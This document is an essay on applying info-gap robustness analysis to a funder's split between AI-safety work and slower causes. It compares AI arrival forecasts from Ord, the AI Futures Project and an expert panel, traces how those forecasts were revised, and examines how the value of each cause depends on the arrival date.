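# Info-gap robustness of cause rankings to errors in AI timeline forecasts

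## What info-gap analysis asks about a forecast of AI's arrival

Info-gap analysis tests a decision that rests on an uncertain estimate. The analyst starts from the best available estimate, supposes that the truth is further and further from it, and looks for the point at which the decision stops giving an acceptable result. Engineers first used the method on machines and structures. It also fits a problem in philanthropy, where the uncertain estimate is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will transform the world.

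A funder must decide how to split a budget between AI work, such as research on keeping advanced systems under human control, and causes that take decades to produce benefits, such as building up a scientific field or a public health service. If AI transforms the world in three years, most of the slow causes will not have had time to produce results, and AI work that starts late will be too late to help. If the change takes forty years, the slow causes will have the time they need, and some of today's AI work may concern systems that nobody uses any more. The best split depends on a date that nobody knows and about which forecasters disagree widely.

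In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses "transformative AI" for AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the global rate of technological progress or by making half of all people permanently unemployable. Ord picks this threshold because most plans need to produce results before the world crosses it. Other forecasters use different thresholds, so two people who name different years may be forecasting different events.

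An arrival distribution describes a forecaster's beliefs more fully than a single year does, because it gives a probability for each possible date, including never. Ord's distribution has its median at 2038, so Ord thinks arrival before that year is about as likely as arrival after it. The middle 80% of the distribution runs from 3 to 100 years away, and the chance of arrival within the next five years is about 1 in 5.

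A funder with a probability distribution over AI arrival dates can calculate a project's expected value by multiplying its value under each date by the probability of that date and adding the results. For example, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, the publisher's delay and a year or more in readers' hands. Suppose the book is worth 100 if it gets those five years and zero if transformative AI comes first. (Both values are invented, and a real book might keep some value after AI arrives.) If the chance of early arrival is 1 in 5, the book's expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

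That figure of 80 already accounts for Ord's uncertainty about when AI will arrive, but not for the possibility that 1 in 5 is the wrong probability. If the chance of arrival within five years should have been 1 in 2, the book's expected value was only 50, and the funder could not have learned this from the original distribution. A forecast's probabilities express uncertainty about when AI will arrive, but they cannot express error in the forecast itself. Because AI will arrive at most once, repeated trials cannot reveal the right probability. The error is perhaps best understood as the distance between the funder's forecast and the one a much better-informed forecaster would have given.

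Ord advises hedging by spreading work over early and late arrival dates instead of betting on one. Hedging addresses uncertainty within the forecast, but a funder can hedge perfectly against a distribution that is itself wrong. Info-gap analysis addresses errors in the distribution.

### Origins in mechanical reliability

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Haifa, developed info-gap theory. According to Technion's *How Did Info-Gap Theory Start?*, it grew out of work on the assay of materials, then mechanical systems, then mechanical reliability, and became a general theory of decision only in its fourth stage. The reliability work explains the theory's form. Engineers had usually treated reliability as the probability that a part would do its job. In Technion's *Mechanical Reliability*, Ben-Haim points out that many of the uncertainties come from unfamiliar environments, new materials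 and new uses of old technology. An engineer can write down a probability distribution for these, but checking it may be very laborious. The "information gap" is the gap between what the engineer knows and what a sound design requires.

Ben-Haim proposed judging a design by how wrong the models and data can be while it still meets its specification, rather than by its estimated chance of failure. The engineer prefers the design that tolerates more error. Ben-Haim's *Robust Reliability in the Mechanical Sciences* (1996) set out this approach for machines. *Information Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim 2001; second edition 2006) presented the general theory and extended the approach to economics, project management, environmental management and medical decisions, among other fields.

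The second half of the theory concerns how wrong the estimate must be before a result far better than expected becomes possible, which Ben-Haim calls opportuneness. The funder's worry about a mistaken forecast belongs to the first half, robustness.

Robust satisficing means choosing the option that meets a fixed requirement over the widest range of error. The economist Herbert Simon used "satisfice" to mean choosing a course of action that is good enough for the purpose. In i2Insights' *Managing innovation dilemmas*, Ben-Haim recommends robust satisficing under deep uncertainty, where too little is known to aim for the best possible outcome. Ben-Haim (2010) concedes that info-gap theory is unnecessary where understanding is good, and that ordinary probability is enough in those cases.

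### Three inputs, and a bridge

An info-gap analysis needs a model of outcomes, a model of uncertainty and a performance target. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, introduces these using the example of a beam supported at both ends and carrying an uncertain load.

The model of outcomes connects the load to the strain on the bridge. For a load of $w$ per metre, spread evenly over a span of length $L$, the bending is greatest at the middle, where it equals $wL^2/8$. The performance target is to keep the bending from exceeding a critical value $M$, beyond which the bridge fails. The model of uncertainty starts from the engineer's best estimate of the load, $\tilde{w}$, and includes every load within a distance $h$ of it. Ben-Haim calls $h$ the horizon of uncertainty. At $h = 0$ the set contains only the estimate. As $h$ grows, the set widens, and each larger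 set contains all the smaller ones. These nested sets form the info-gap model. The engineer does not know how large $h$ is, and the method does not require a guess.

The calculation then runs backwards from failure. At horizon $h$ the worst admissible load is $\tilde{w} + h$ along the whole span. Setting the bending from that load equal to the critical value gives $(\tilde{w} + h)L^2/8 = M$, and solving for $h$ gives the largest error that the bridge can bear:

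$$\hat{h} = \frac{8M}{L^2} - \tilde{w}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the span is 10 metres, the critical bending moment is 250 kilonewton-metres and the estimated load is 12 kilonewtons per metre. Then $\hat{h} = 20 - 12 = 8$ kilonewtons per metre, so the true load can exceed the estimate by two thirds before the bridge fails.

Ben-Haim draws two general lessons from this formula. The first is a trade-off in which a stricter target leaves less room for error. If the engineer requires the bending to stay below 200, the tolerable error falls from 8 to 4. The second, which he calls zeroing, is that a target equal to the estimated outcome leaves no room for error. The estimated load produces a bending of exactly 150, so if the engineer requires no more than 150, any load above the estimate breaks the requirement. Similarly, a funder who picks the portfolio with the highest expected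 value under the forecast, and counts on receiving that value, will fall short if the forecast is wrong in the unfavorable direction.

The number 8 does not measure how likely an overload is, because an info-gap model assigns no probabilities to the members of its sets. Ben-Haim stresses, in answer to a common misreading, that it does not even treat them as equally likely. Someone who knows what crosses the bridge must still judge whether a margin of two thirds is enough. The margin is also measured from the engineer's estimate, and critics of the theory have mainly attacked this reliance on an initial estimate.

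A forecast of AI's arrival is harder to handle than a load because it is a whole curve of probabilities over dates, but info-gap models can represent uncertain curves. Harp and Vesselinov (2018), in *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory*, studied how much of a chemical spill to dig out of the soil above an aquifer that supplies a town with water. They were uncertain about the flow of contaminant into the aquifer over time, so they drew a best-estimate curve and let the true one depart from it by a growing fraction, through either one huge surge or a run of smaller ones. For each amount of digging, a formula then gave the largest departure at which the water would still meet the legal limit. Ben-Haim explicitly allows the uncertain item to be a probability distribution. Because probabilities cannot exceed one, the possible error in a distribution has a ceiling,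 unlike the error in a load.

For the funder, then, the model of outcomes is the expected value of a portfolio under any given arrival distribution. The model of uncertainty is a family of sets of arrival distributions, which widens around the one that the funder actually uses, the starting forecast. The performance target, $R$, is the lowest expected value that the funder will accept. If $V(q, p)$ stands for the expected value of portfolio $q$ under arrival distribution $p$, and $U(h)$ for the set of distributions within $h$ of the starting forecast, the robustness horizon of the portfolio is

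$$\hat{h}(q, R) = \max\left\{h : \min_{p \in U(h)} V(q, p) \ge R\right\}$$

This portfolio's robustness is how far the set can widen while the worst distribution in it for the portfolio still leaves the funder with at least $R$.

### Missing a target and reversing a ranking

A funder might ask how wrong a forecast of AI's arrival can be before a portfolio misses its target, or how wrong it can be before the ranking of two causes reverses, so that the next pound does more good in the cause that looked worse. The robustness horizon answers the first question. The reversal distance answers the second. It is the smallest error in the forecast at which the next pound would do equal good in either cause, so calculating it requires comparing the causes but not setting a target.

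In the book example, the forecast error that reverses the ranking can differ from the error that makes the book miss the funder's target. Let $p$ now be just the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so that the book's expected value is $100(1 - p)$. A quicker project is worth 60 whatever the date, which is also an invented figure. At Ord's $p = 0.2$, the book leads by 80 to 60. The two are equal at $p = 0.4$, so the reversal distance is 20 percentage points. If the funder requires an expected value of at least 50, the book meets that target until $p = 0.5$, an error of 30 points. An error of 25 points would therefore make the book second best but still good enough. If the target is 70 instead, the book falls short after an error of only 10 points, while it is still the better of the two.

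Ben-Haim's lecture notes work through a ranking of this kind for military equipment. An index of effectiveness gives an innovative mix of tanks, helicopters and antitank weapons about 140,000 points, a standard mix 122,000 and a conservative mix 103,000. Ben-Haim then supposes that the index omits a term that could raise or lower each score by up to a fraction $h$ of the average score of the two mixes being compared. The innovative mix stays ahead of the conservative mix for errors of up to 15%, but ahead of the standard mix only for errors of up to 6.9%. The innovative mix leads the conservative one by about 31% of their average score, but an error half that size can eliminate the lead because one score can fall while the other rises.

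A funder can face a similar problem. If transformative AI is more likely to arrive soon than the forecast implied, slow causes lose value, and urgent AI work may gain it. In the military case, however, each score can be wrong independently, whereas here the values of both causes depend on the same arrival distribution. Some errors in that distribution will raise or lower both values together, so the reversal distance depends on which errors affect the two causes differently.

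### Parts from separate literatures

The materials for such an analysis exist, but in fields that seldom overlap. The method comes from info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim has applied to financial portfolios with uncertain returns. In such portfolios, an investment with a lower estimated return can be more robust than one with a higher estimated return if the target is modest, but less robust if the target is ambitious.

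Some of the forecasters who supply the arrival distributions have seen the need for a method of this sort. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, includes a question about the "minimum viable timeline" for radically transformative AI and treats it as an issue of decision-making under deep uncertainty. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advised governments to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. They recommended contingency planning with agreed triggers for reassessment, which suits an agency that can revise its plans as evidence comes in. This is less helpful to a funder who must commit to a funding split this year and wants to know how much forecast error that split can tolerate.

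Sam Hilton came closest to joining the fields. *How to think about an uncertain future*, Hilton's post on the Effective Altruism Forum from before October 2021, addresses longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Hilton argues that expected value calculations work well for comparing global health charities with good evidence behind them, but are often the wrong tool under high uncertainty, and that longtermists should borrow tools from people who plan for armies, banks and a changing climate. Hilton includes info-gap theory among these tools, but gives it only one line and no worked example. Hilton also values these tools because they don't need predicted probabilities, whereas an info-gap analysis of AI's arrival keeps the forecast and the expected values and tests how far the forecast can be trusted. This use of the theory is more modest than the one Hilton had in mind,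 but Ben-Haim's own account allows it.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an info-gap study of how to divide money between AI work and other causes. So there is no published figure for how much error in a real funder's AI forecast its allocation could tolerate.

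## The starting forecast and how wrong such forecasts have been

An info-gap analysis measures error from a starting forecast, and a funder has several to choose from. In the first half of 2026, Toby Ord, Daniel Kokotajlo and a panel of AI experts all gave probabilities for when AI would arrive, and some of their medians are two decades or more apart. The medians differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they were forecasting different events.

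### Three forecasts and three thresholds

By Ord's definition, transformative AI could also take over the world if its goals conflicted with humanity's. In a July interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord kept to his March forecast, which had a median of 2038. He could not rule out arrival within nine months, but he had several reasons for leaving half the probability after 2038. Nobody knows how many more abilities AI must master once it has beaten the present benchmarks. Spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its recent rate. The largest recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer and training can repeat until the answers are right, but most other work cannot be checked this way. Ord thinks the field may need a conceptual breakthrough if larger systems have not reached the threshold by the mid-2030s.

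Kokotajlo, a co-author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI early. He forecasts when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the distribution given in Ord's essay for Forethought, the most likely year is 2028, but the chance of arrival by then is only 27%. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, with 28% in the current term (which ends in January 2029), 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later.

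The third forecast comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others who answer regular surveys. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey of April and May 2026, which asked when more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. To qualify as AGI, a system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would reach this agreement before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

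The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance by 2065 is about 60%, so the overall median falls between 2050 and 2065.

Kokotajlo's threshold is a level of ability, which a system could reach inside a data centre before the outside world changes much. Ord told Wiblin that a superintelligent system might need six months to 20 years longer to perform well in senior jobs, depending on the job, because some experience can only be gained in real time. Ord's date could therefore be several years later than Kokotajlo's even if they agreed about the technology.

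The LEAP experts' answers also depend heavily on the threshold. The same survey asked how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture, as a technology of the millennium, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. These add up to 35%, well above the figure of about 20% that their AGI answers imply for 2039. A funder who, like Ord, cares about changes to civilisation could reasonably infer that the panel expects them sooner than its AGI forecast suggests.

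### From yearly forecasts to three periods

Three periods are enough to separate projects that need a few years from projects that need decades, so a funder does not need a probability for every year.

| Forecast | By about 2030 | 2031–2038 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Kokotajlo | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| LEAP experts | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Ord's 1 in 5 chance within five years gives 0.20 for the first period, and his median of 2038 leaves about 0.30 for the middle period and 0.50 for the last. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 puts half of his probability in the first period. His probabilities for the three presidential terms add up to 0.76, so the middle period gets 0.26. For the LEAP experts, the chance by 2039 is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, which covers the first two periods combined.

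These conversions are rough. The boundaries differ by a year or so. Ord's five years end in early 2031, Kokotajlo's third term ends in January 2037, and the LEAP figure is for 2039. Multiplying the panel's medians gives only an approximation, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. The split of LEAP's 0.20 into 0.05 and 0.15 is an assumption, because the panel's published results include no AGI probability for 2030.

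In the worked example, the funder starts with Ord's forecast of (0.20, 0.30, 0.50). His threshold suits the purpose because it marks the deadline for most plans. Ord also tries to forecast what will happen, and he calls forecasting what *could* happen a common mistake. A funder needs a probability that allows for deliberate slowdowns, but some other forecasters now estimate how soon AI would arrive without them.

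None of this shows that Ord's forecast is the most accurate of the three. He made it in March 2026, and some prominent forecasters have since moved towards much earlier dates.

### Four revisions in twelve months

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes its models and many of the assumptions behind its forecasts, so outsiders can see what changed each time. The original scenario was less definite than its title. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing.

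In December 2025 the project introduced a new model and moved its dates later. The model's first milestone, an automated coder, is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032. By April they had moved their medians to mid 2028 and mid 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The forecast for AI at the level of top experts, Kokotajlo's threshold in the table, also moved about a year and a half earlier, so his row was out of date within weeks of Ord's essay.

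Some of the April change came from new measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. After results from new models, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The rest of the change came partly from his judgement of how capable an automated coder must be. He had assumed that it must succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With steady doubling every four months, this reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

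In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly earlier. They had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar answers, which he took as some reason for more confidence. Halstead trusted the model less and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly to allow for unknown problems.

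The largest revision came less than three months later, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though its researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

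Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. On 10 November, all the forecasters in the group expected such a system to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development by a substantial amount. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work as well as top experts would arrive before 2028.

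The Kokotajlo distribution that Ord reported in March gave a 28% chance of top-expert AI by January 2029. The November forecasters gave a 35% to 65% chance of it by January 2028. On this rough comparison, their chance of arrival by January 2029 is at least 7 percentage points higher than Kokotajlo's, and at least 37 points higher at the top of the range. Part of the increase may reflect the assumption of no deliberate slowdown, which the group adopted consistently only in August.

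The evidence for the November revision is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it. Lifland and colleagues reran their earlier model and kept only the simulated futures that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November. This moved the median date for a superhuman AI researcher to February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later again. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The filtered result depends on simulated futures that the model's builders had thought very unlikely, and they could not establish why the model had been wrong.

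Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was somewhat less than 50% likely. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and argued that they should have made many of these revisions months earlier. If he is right, the November change was partly a late correction of an old error.

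### The wider record

Most forecasters outside the AI Futures Project also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies tended to expect slightly faster progress than occurred, and the changes they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

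Todd expected fast AI progress and still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%.

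The LEAP experts, who have the latest AGI dates in the table, have underestimated the pace of progress on several near-term questions. In the survey that produced their AGI forecast, their median prediction was that the best model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could manage 3.1-hour tasks. Benchmark results were already outpacing most panelists' expectations in an earlier survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

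This is a reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, but it does not show by how much. Funders care about changes in the world, which test scores don't directly measure. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd notes that they were right. A forecaster could underestimate every benchmark and still be right about when AI transforms civilisation, if good scores take a long time to translate into economic and social change.

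Forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median 2025 forecast for a software repair test was 88% and the result was 81%, although forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by more. The scenario in *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but even the score for a past forecast can change considerably within a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and the August estimate was 70–90%. By November, the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's figures was five months ahead of the scenario.

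Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has been wrong in both directions on a single question. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported an expected date of January 2026 for "weakly general" AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. That month passed without it, and the forecast later moved to September 2027. For the site's more demanding definition of general AI, the date was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

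AI researchers' median forecast for high-level machine intelligence also moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. In 2022 they thought AI would not write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they changed that to 2025, though AI could arguably do it already.

### Why past revisions do not set a limit

The size of a revision after strong new evidence partly shows how far the earlier forecast was from a much better-informed one. On Kokotajlo's threshold, the chance of arrival by January 2029 rose by between 7 and more than 37 percentage points in eight months, if the November range is a fair guide to his view. Errors of tens of percentage points in the chance of early arrival therefore seem realistic.

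A careful forecast can still need a large revision. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI arrives by 2030 and then responds perfectly to every piece of evidence. AI must arrive by 2030 in 60% of the futures where this forecaster's probability later reaches 60%. But it arrives by 2030 in only 20% of all futures, so this 40-point rise can happen in at most one third (0.20/0.60) of them.

Repeated errors in one direction are stronger evidence of faulty forecasting, because a perfect forecaster would have no reason to expect the next revision to move the date earlier rather than later. Todd's results seem to show such a fault, though they cover only 18 months of unusually fast progress. For a funder who has already spent the money, a probability that was 30 points too low does the same harm whether the forecaster reasoned badly or needed evidence that nobody had.

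A funder also cannot treat the largest past revision as the largest possible error. A revision is the difference between two forecasts, and because transformative AI has not yet arrived, no one knows which was closer. If METR's evidence misled the AI Futures Project, the November forecast may be further from the truth than the one it replaced. Even if the evidence is sound, the revision may have been too small.

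The revisions are also far from independent. METR's measurements influenced the AI Futures Project in both April and November, and other forecasters revised their views after the same November report. Ten people who revise their forecasts because of one report provide much less information about forecast error than ten people with separate evidence. Longer records of benchmark results would help only partly, because nobody knows which score corresponds to transformative AI.

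The starting forecast puts the chance of arrival by about 2030 at 20%. The only firm limit on its error is that a probability must lie between 0% and 100%, so the true figure can be at most 80 percentage points higher or 20 lower.

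## How the value of each cause depends on the arrival date

A mistaken forecast of AI's arrival harms a funder only if the value of the spending changes with the date. If a project is worth 2 whether transformative AI arrives in 2029 or in 2060, its expected value is 2 under every arrival distribution, and the funder does not need to know how wrong the forecast is. But if a project is worth 9 under early arrival and 1 under late arrival, a funder whose forecast puts 10 percentage points too much probability on early arrival will overestimate the project's value by 0.1 × (9 − 1) = 0.8. A payoff profile lists the value of a unit of spending on a cause for each arrival period, so a funder can use it to see how much such errors matter.

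Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, modelled how much wrong dates harm the plans of a funder who spends only on reducing risk from AI. If the funder was nearly certain of a median arrival date around 2039, then correctly became nearly certain of a median of 2027, changing the spending schedule could raise the discounted chance of success by 40%. The opposite correction raised it by 20%. Changes of less than 10 percentage points in the funder's confidence made almost no difference. Correcting the dates helped least when Cook assumed that making AI go well is easy, probably because the funder would then do well on almost any schedule. Cook guessed the model's inputs, so the percentages are only illustrative.

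### When AI work has most leverage

Leverage is how much good a unit of work does if AI arrives at a given time, leaving aside how likely that time is. The funder later multiplies leverage by the probability of that arrival time, so an estimate that already included that probability would count it twice.

The usual argument that work on AI risk has more leverage if AI arrives early rests on neglectedness and tractability. *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026), a post for the large grantmaker Coefficient Giving, summarizes both points from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AI takes longer, many more people, including world leaders, will work on its risks, and existing projects will have more time to produce results, so extra work will add less. If AI arrives soon, funders can target their money more precisely, because they probably already know which companies and countries will build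 it, roughly which techniques they will use, and which political leaders will be in office.

The neglectedness argument is at least a decade old. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave it a mathematical form. Nobody knew how hard AI safety would be, even to within a factor of ten, so Cotton-Barratt assumed that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total work done before AI arrives. Doubling the work then adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the field starts with 100 researchers or 10,000. An extra unit of work adds an amount proportional to $1/r$, where $r$ is the total. For early arrival ($S$, within 20 years) and late arrival ($L$, 20 to 70 years away), the relative value of a unit of work is

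$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of each case and $n$ is how relevant today's work would be to it. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios, with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival seemed less than a quarter as likely as late arrival. The leverage ratio, which leaves out the probabilities, is 15.

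Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work today attracts more work later. This favours preparing for late arrival, because the extra work has longer to grow. Preparing for late arrival was then about one and a half times as valuable after allowing for probability, but early leverage was still three times as high. The estimates behind these figures varied enormously, with the researchers' answers for the ratio of total work running from 1.4 to 30. Cotton-Barratt also defined "soon" as up to 2035, which covers most of the first two periods in the worked example, so neither ratio transfers directly.

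tlevin proposes a multiplier of 3 for the years before 2029, 1 for 2029–2036 and 1/3 for later years. These can change a decision by themselves. Greenblatt roughly estimated that 15% of the important decisions about AI (weighted by importance) will fall before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. The multipliers turn these shares into 44%, 43% and 13%. tlevin considers someone who could start a policy job in 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree, which would make each later year until 2036 40% more effective. Without the multipliers, the degree wins by 1.4 × 45 = 63 to 60. With them, it loses by 1.4 × 43 = 60 to 87.

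The multipliers have a weak basis. tlevin got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and warns that they may be totally wrong. They are also meant for the time when people make the important decisions, which Greenblatt puts noticeably later than the time when AI reaches the relevant abilities. The worked example applies them to arrival dates instead, which makes them even less reliable.

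A funder has particular reason to doubt the 3. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill compare three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They point out that the value of work to prevent an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people would lose in a takeover. Most arguments about leverage consider only the reduction in risk, but the value of the future may also depend on the date.

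To estimate that value, they each multiplied four probabilities, all assuming no AI takeover: that no tiny group seizes control of the world, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that enough people with good values hold power, and that moral reflection and bargaining between value systems do not fail. Taylor's product was 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, while MacAskill's was 0.044 and 0.068. The ratios of the 2035 figure to the 2027 figure were similar, at 1.29 and 1.54, so they judged the future to be worth about 30–50% more on medium timelines than on short ones. A small group is more likely to seize power if AI arrives quickly. The 2045 future was worth less than the 2035 one, mainly because authoritarian governments would have more influence by then.

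This calculation is rough, and Taylor and MacAskill both said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put the short timeline first. Their practical test is easier to defend than the numbers. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point if AI came in 2035 would do more good by focusing on 2027 only if they could cut the risk by more than about 1.5 points in that scenario. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers could do this. They are less convinced about funders, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well when there is no time to start organisations or train people. A slower transition might also let funders hire large numbers of human-level AI researchers that remain under human control.

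They conclude that work against AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI is 2–10 years away, with direct work best at the shorter end of that range and funding at the longer end. Other work to improve the future, such as preventing coups or improving public reasoning, probably has the most leverage if AI is more than 10 years away, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover and enjoy the improvement.

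If tlevin's multipliers count only reductions in risk, allowing for the value of the future lowers the first from 3 to between 2 and 2.3. If funding has most leverage around 2035, the first multiplier should be below 1. The 3 : 1 : 1/3 profile therefore suits a researcher who can start immediately better than it suits a funder.

Which arrival dates to focus on also depends on how likely catastrophe is. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* notes that someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely will expect most of the danger to lie in unusually early arrivals, and should work on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may see a realistic chance of success only if AI arrives late. Delaney leans towards acting on the 30th percentile of one's distribution of arrival dates, which falls in the middle period under the starting forecast.

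### Three arguments that AI undercuts other causes

AI might solve today's problems, end the world, or make current plans obsolete. Each possibility is a good reason to doubt some projects in global health, animal welfare or nuclear war. None justifies writing off a whole cause, although some people argue that AI makes work on these causes nearly useless.

Even if a safe superintelligence could eradicate malaria in 2035, a malaria charity would have done years of good by then. Most problems also take more than invention to solve. Good HIV drugs exist, but patients lose access to them when governments stop paying for delivery. Mousa, a programme officer at Coefficient Giving, describes a future in which AI greatly speeds up drug design but has much less effect on clinical trials, regulatory review and manufacturing. Poor countries would then need trial sites and capable regulators, which take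 years to build. AI could make this kind of work more valuable, provided that it is finished in time.

AI might help end factory farming by making cultured meat cheap, and with enough capital, companies could perhaps build the plants within a couple of years. But customers may not want cultured meat, and meat companies will also use AI to raise their profits and defend their business. An AI that faithfully follows most people's present wishes would not necessarily end factory farming.

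At least one large funder gives the argument some weight. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase in grants recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in future. A secondary reason was that transformative AI, if all goes well, could make the world far richer and reduce the need for such giving, so a fixed sum is more useful now than later.

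The argument from extinction depends heavily on how likely extinction is. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, other causes keep all the good they do beforehand and about 90% of their later value. Nuclear war could also wipe out the benefits of most charity, yet few people think everyone should work on preventing it. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* points out that charities which help people now look better to someone who is 99% sure of extinction, because there is almost no long-term future left to influence. Slow projects do lose value because of this risk, and they lose more under early arrival if, as Taylor and MacAskill believe, a takeover is more likely then.

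One argument for funders to save their money until AI has finished changing laws, markets and institutions is that these changes could make current plans obsolete. But a field that stops work loses staff and expertise, and may have nobody left to help when the changes come. Some of the field's knowledge will probably last, such as evidence about what makes chickens suffer. Much AI work also depends on today's companies and techniques, so the argument for waiting applies to it too.

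Another reply, that unknown effects cancel out in expectation because AI is as likely to help a plan as to wreck it, seems too generous to plans that rely on particular institutions. A supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens is worth nothing once the supermarket has gone, and it is hard to see what equally large gain would balance that loss. For advocates who think they cannot predict or influence AI's course, *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* recommends treating a project's effects after AI transforms the world as worth about zero.

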